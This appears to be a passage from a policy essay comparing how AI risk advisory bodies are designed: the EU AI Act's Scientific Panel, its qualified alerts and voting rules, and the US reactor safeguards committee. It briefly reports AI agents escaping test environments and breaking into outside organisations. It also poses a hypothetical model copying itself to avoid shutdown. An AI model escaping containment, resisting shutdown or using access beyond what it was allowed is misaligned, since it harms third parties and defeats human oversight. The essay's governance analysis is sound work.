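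Companies and civil society would each have had an advisory council, which could comment on drafts and, if its members agreed unanimously, add footnotes. The experts would also have appointed four working groups, including one on capabilities and risks, explicitly including loss of control. Morse and colleagues wanted access to what companies know, so they would have allowed up to three people with industry ties to join each group. Company employees could have taken part in the research but not in the final drafting.

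The UN accepted the general aim but not the ban. Members of the Scientific Panel must declare that they will take no instructions from any government or other source. This declaration addresses orders from an employer, but it does less about the milder pressure on someone who hopes to keep a job. The ban would have removed that pressure, but it would also have excluded some people who know the newest models best.

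Morse and colleagues also wanted a written record of disagreement. The experts would follow a norm of including every credible position, so a minority could get its view into the text without persuading everyone else. Forty governments would sit on a separate council. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

The Oxford rule would protect a disputed warning much better than strict consensus, under which any one of the 40 states could block it. A state that disliked the warning would have to find 26 others to vote to remove it. But the council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states together could refuse to pass it until the experts softened the warning.

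## Separating technical warnings from stakeholder advice

The Oxford proposal would have required scientists to win a vote of governments before publishing their report. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them, instead lets a body of experts send warnings directly to the regulator. A separate body of companies, campaigners and academics gives broader advice. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of both bodies on 1 June 2026.

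If one body gives technical warnings and another gives stakeholder advice, scientists should be able to raise a rare, severe risk without first persuading anyone who would lose money if regulators acted on it. Affected groups can argue openly for their interests without having to present themselves as neutral experts.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, who serve as individuals. The European Commission chose 174 members for the Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants. The forum also has five permanent members: the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations (FRA, 2026).

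| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for selection | Expertise, and independence from AI providers | A balance of interests |
| Employees of AI providers | Barred | Eligible |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models | The whole AI Act |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Strongest formal power | Qualified alerts about particular models | Opinions and recommendations |

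*Article 67*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Forum to balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones. This weights its membership toward stakeholders almost by design. Members meet at least twice a year.

The delay in appointing the Forum's members is poor evidence that the Commission cared less about stakeholders than about scientists, because the Scientific Panel's members had to wait just as long. Applications for both bodies closed in September 2025. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* objects that seven months later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had still not announced the Forum's members.

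The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI analytics company. The AI Office then presented subjects it wanted advice on and invited members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. A discussion of agents could easily turn to the risk of losing control of them, so the Forum may yet take up severe risks, though it would do so because officials had put agents on the list.

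### Who counts as independent

Applicants for the Scientific Panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists loss of control under two of these areas, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one. The Commission also wanted people who know about discrimination and fundamental rights. Because it was looking for specialists in severe risks, the Panel is a poor test of what independent experts would raise without prompting.

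Nationality also limits who can be chosen. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) guarantees each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, at least one member if it has a qualified applicant, and allows no country more than three. If all 30 countries had a qualified applicant, the guaranteed places would fill half the Panel. A country with ten outstanding specialists in biological weapons could have only three of them on the Panel.

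Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare their interests from the past five years, including relevant facts about close relatives. Former employees can serve, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is on the Panel. This seems a sensible compromise, because someone who has worked inside a developer knows what to ask for.

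A researcher whose institute earns money by testing developers' models is a harder case. The ban covers the expert's own contracts, but experts also report support for their institution on the declaration form, so officials have to judge how much that support matters.

Someone can be independent of AI companies and still have a prior opinion. The Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The members nominated him, but a sceptic might still object that the Commission has put someone who already took these dangers seriously in charge of assessing them.

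### Staff, pay and access to evidence

The AI Office receives the Panel's warnings and also helps run the Panel. The Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, which must agree to the Panel's rules of procedure before the Panel can adopt them. After consulting the chair, the Commission decides which members work on each task.

Members can also start work on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so time spent preparing an unrequested warning is unpaid.

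To get evidence from a company, the rapporteur (the member who leads a task) needs the backing of at least a third of the Panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Office agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally three people in total, may read what the company sends. This protects trade secrets but deliberately recreates the hidden-profile problem. The other 57 members may have to vote on a warning without seeing the evidence that persuaded their colleagues.

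### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the Panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Suppose two members read test results in which a new model copied itself to an outside computer to avoid being shut down.

Two members can start preparing an alert at once, without anyone's permission. If a third member joins them, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the secretariat must publish its conclusions.

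They must then show that the case meets one of two conditions in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Panel must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the legal test for a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard, so the two members need not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

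The alert must include a contact at the company, a description of the facts, the Panel's reasons and anything else the members consider relevant.

The Panel then votes on the alert, which needs a simple majority of the Panel's members, or 31 when all 60 seats are filled. On the plain wording, not taking part has the same effect as voting against. If 40 members took part and 30 supported the alert, it would fail. The Panel's rules may reduce this effect by allowing a silence procedure, under which anyone who does not object counts as agreeing.

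Even so, a majority rule protects a warning far better than strict consensus would in a body of this size.

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks the Panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. After informing a board of EU member states, the Office may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk. If it takes any of these steps, three Panel members advise on them. Otherwise it closes the alert.

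The AI Office therefore has to reach a decision on an alert, but it can decide to take no action. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", whereas Article 90 states only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The implementing regulation also requires reasons for refusing a request for documents but not for closing an alert.

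The vote may be a bigger obstacle for disputed risks. Suppose 30% of the Panel's members, the same share as on the imaginary panel of 20, feared that a model could cause a catastrophe. Those 18 members would be 13 votes short of issuing an alert and two short of being able to ask for the company's documents.

### No known alert

There is no public sign that the Panel has issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes the Panel's work to that date and mentions no alerts. The Panel could have issued one confidentially, since alerts are sent through a secure channel and are not on the list of documents the secretariat must publish.

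The Panel has nevertheless spent much of its first six months on severe risks. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October. According to the European Commission, members also discussed self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor the newest models. Seven years earlier, the EU's expert group noted in a footnote that many people considered such developments unrealistic.

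After that meeting, Panel members contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Members had discussed that subject in October, so their advice may have influenced the questions, though officials could have thought of the subject themselves.

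The AI Office did all this without an alert because it can use its powers on its own initiative. Alerts matter most when officials have missed a danger or would rather not deal with it, and neither was true here. Two companies' models had just attacked other organisations, so almost any panel would have discussed loss of control that month.

The incidents also exposed a legal problem that no panel can solve. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests. If the lawyers are right, 31 experts could warn about a dangerous model in a developer's laboratory, and the AI Office might be unable to act until the company released it.

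### The American reactor committee

American nuclear regulators have had a separate technical body since the 1950s. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that it lacked the information to be confident that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and did not publish the committee's letter. Congress was angry and established the committee by law in 1957. The committee, limited to 15 members, had to review every application to build or run a nuclear power plant, and its reports became public.

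The committee had no veto, and the Detroit reactor went ahead. In 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though without a harmful release of radioactivity.

In November 1965 the committee wrote to the AEC about a rarer danger, the sudden rupture of the thick steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. Engineers had designed safety systems to cope with broken pipes, but a burst vessel could leave the core without cooling and throw debris through the containment building. The committee considered this very unlikely, but because utilities were planning larger reactors closer to cities, it recommended better inspection and ways of limiting the damage if a vessel did burst.

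The nuclear industry disliked the letter, and the committee got little of the protection it had asked for. The AEC never required every plant to be able to withstand a burst vessel. The government and industry did do much of what the committee had asked to prevent a burst, with more research on thick steel and stricter inspections.

No commercial reactor vessel has burst since. That may be because better steel and inspection averted the danger, or because the danger was always negligible. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the main steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The danger was at least real enough to justify the inspections.

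Critics of the committee have long objected that its members come from the same laboratories, universities and companies as the people whose designs they review. In the 1960s, many members worked in a field that depended on the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The 1965 letter shows that this closeness did not stop the members from raising a severe risk that had never materialized and that the industry did not want to discuss.

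The reactor committee's narrow expertise may still have left gaps. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with fairly ordinary equipment faults, and operators made it much worse by misreading their instruments. The presidential commission on the accident criticised the whole nuclear establishment for concentrating on large equipment failures and neglecting the people in the control room. This gives defenders of broad panels a strong example, but the commission wanted to keep the reactor committee and strengthen it.

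Being required by law has only partly protected the committee. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the AEC's successor to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

### Smaller changes to procedure

A government that does not want a second advisory body could change how its existing one works. Several changes are inexpensive, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and most of it comes from fields other than AI.

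Published minority opinions would let the 18 worried members of the hypothetical Panel explain their concerns to the AI Office. The regulation does not give an outvoted minority the right to publish one, although the Panel's own rules might. Experience suggests that the form of dissent matters. No member of the EU's 2018 expert group used the option to refuse to sign and write a dissent. Members of the American reactor committee can add comments to a letter while still supporting it, which loses them much less goodwill. Ireland's published complaint about the interim AI safety report also shows that an objector can be heard without delaying the text. But Ireland complained that the report was too alarming, and a right of dissent will help people who want to play down a warning as often as people who want to strengthen one.

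If members privately wrote down their estimates before any discussion, comparing those estimates with the report would show whether it is milder than what they believe. Without them, nobody can check a suspicion like Jonathan Shanklin's about the climate assessments. Stasser and Titus could measure how discussion changed students' preferences only because they had asked about them beforehand.

Asking for estimates first also has a risk, because groups in a later experiment did much worse when they began with preferences instead of facts. A panel should therefore keep the estimates sealed until members have gone through the evidence. Even then, some members may feel committed to a number once they have written it down.

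Reporting the range of estimates has better support, because a median can hide deep disagreement. The range belongs beside the main figure, since many readers of the 2007 sea-level projections gave the numbers more weight than the accompanying warning. If a panel puts its median in the summary and the disagreement in an appendix, most ministers will see only the median. Reporting how many members chose each level, as well as the highest and lowest answers, would keep a single outlier from making the whole panel look divided.

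Assigning a critic to argue against the draft is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Groups whose members had to argue for different candidates decided no better than other groups. Colleagues can easily discount an argument from someone who is only playing a part. A second member who really fears the risk may be more useful, as the 1985 experiment suggested. An assigned critic could still help with narrower tasks, such as asking why the draft has no section on biological weapons.

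The remaining idea is to require panels to list the risks they considered and set aside, with their reasons. No experiment directly supports this, but several panels would have had to justify their choices under such a rule. The 2018 group would have had to explain why it let "very low" probability become "unrealistic" in the view of many, and the US national committee why its January 2025 draft omitted loss of control, which it had described in 2023.

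Such a list might need only one sentence for each risk, such as "We left out self-improving AI because our task was to advise companies on systems they use today." Readers could then accept the reason or look for another body to assess the risk. Panels might give stock reasons, and the duty would not help with dangers that no member had thought of. But it would let outsiders tell whether a panel had left out a risk deliberately or by oversight, which they can rarely do now.

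### Objections to a separate technical body

The most practical objection is that officials can ignore a technical body as easily as any other. The AEC did so in 1956, and the AI Office could close an alert after two weeks. The AI Office may also lack the staff to act on an alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article reporting that the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 staff, and quotes the German MEP Axel Voss as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

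Congress dealt with this problem in 1957 by making the reactor committee's reports public. The EU could require the AI Office to announce each alert and its reasons for closing it. An alert might explain how to make a model help with a weapon, so the office could announce the alert immediately but withhold the details until the company has fixed the fault.

A technical body may also draw on too narrow a field. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU's Panel, co-chairs the UN's and leads the International AI Safety Report, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Several other members of the EU Panel, including Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Gleave and Hjalmar Wijk, come from organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. They are obvious people to ask about loss of control, but they might share assumptions that a sceptic such as Yann LeCun would question. The Panel is broader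 than those names suggest, though, as it also includes the lawyer Michèle Finck and Judith Simon, who studies the ethics of information technology.

Finally, experts still have to decide which harms justify an alert. The Act's definition of systemic risk, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, covers damage to fundamental rights and society as well as to health and safety, as long as it can spread widely. So a fraud-ranking program that wrongly stops benefits in one city would probably not justify an alert, however much harm it caused. Some members may also feel that loss of control over a future system is too speculative to be "concrete". Their knowledge of AI will help them judge what a model can do, but not how much evidence an alert should require.

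Having two bodies adds a risk that each will leave a problem to the other. The Scientific Panel might test whether a shutdown command works and leave staffing questions to the Forum, while the Forum assumes that the Panel is handling everything related to shutdown. Neither would then ask the night-shift operator whether anyone dares to use the command. The leaders of the two bodies met in November to discuss how to work together. The Panel could also call such operators to a hearing if three members request one and the chair and secretariat agree.
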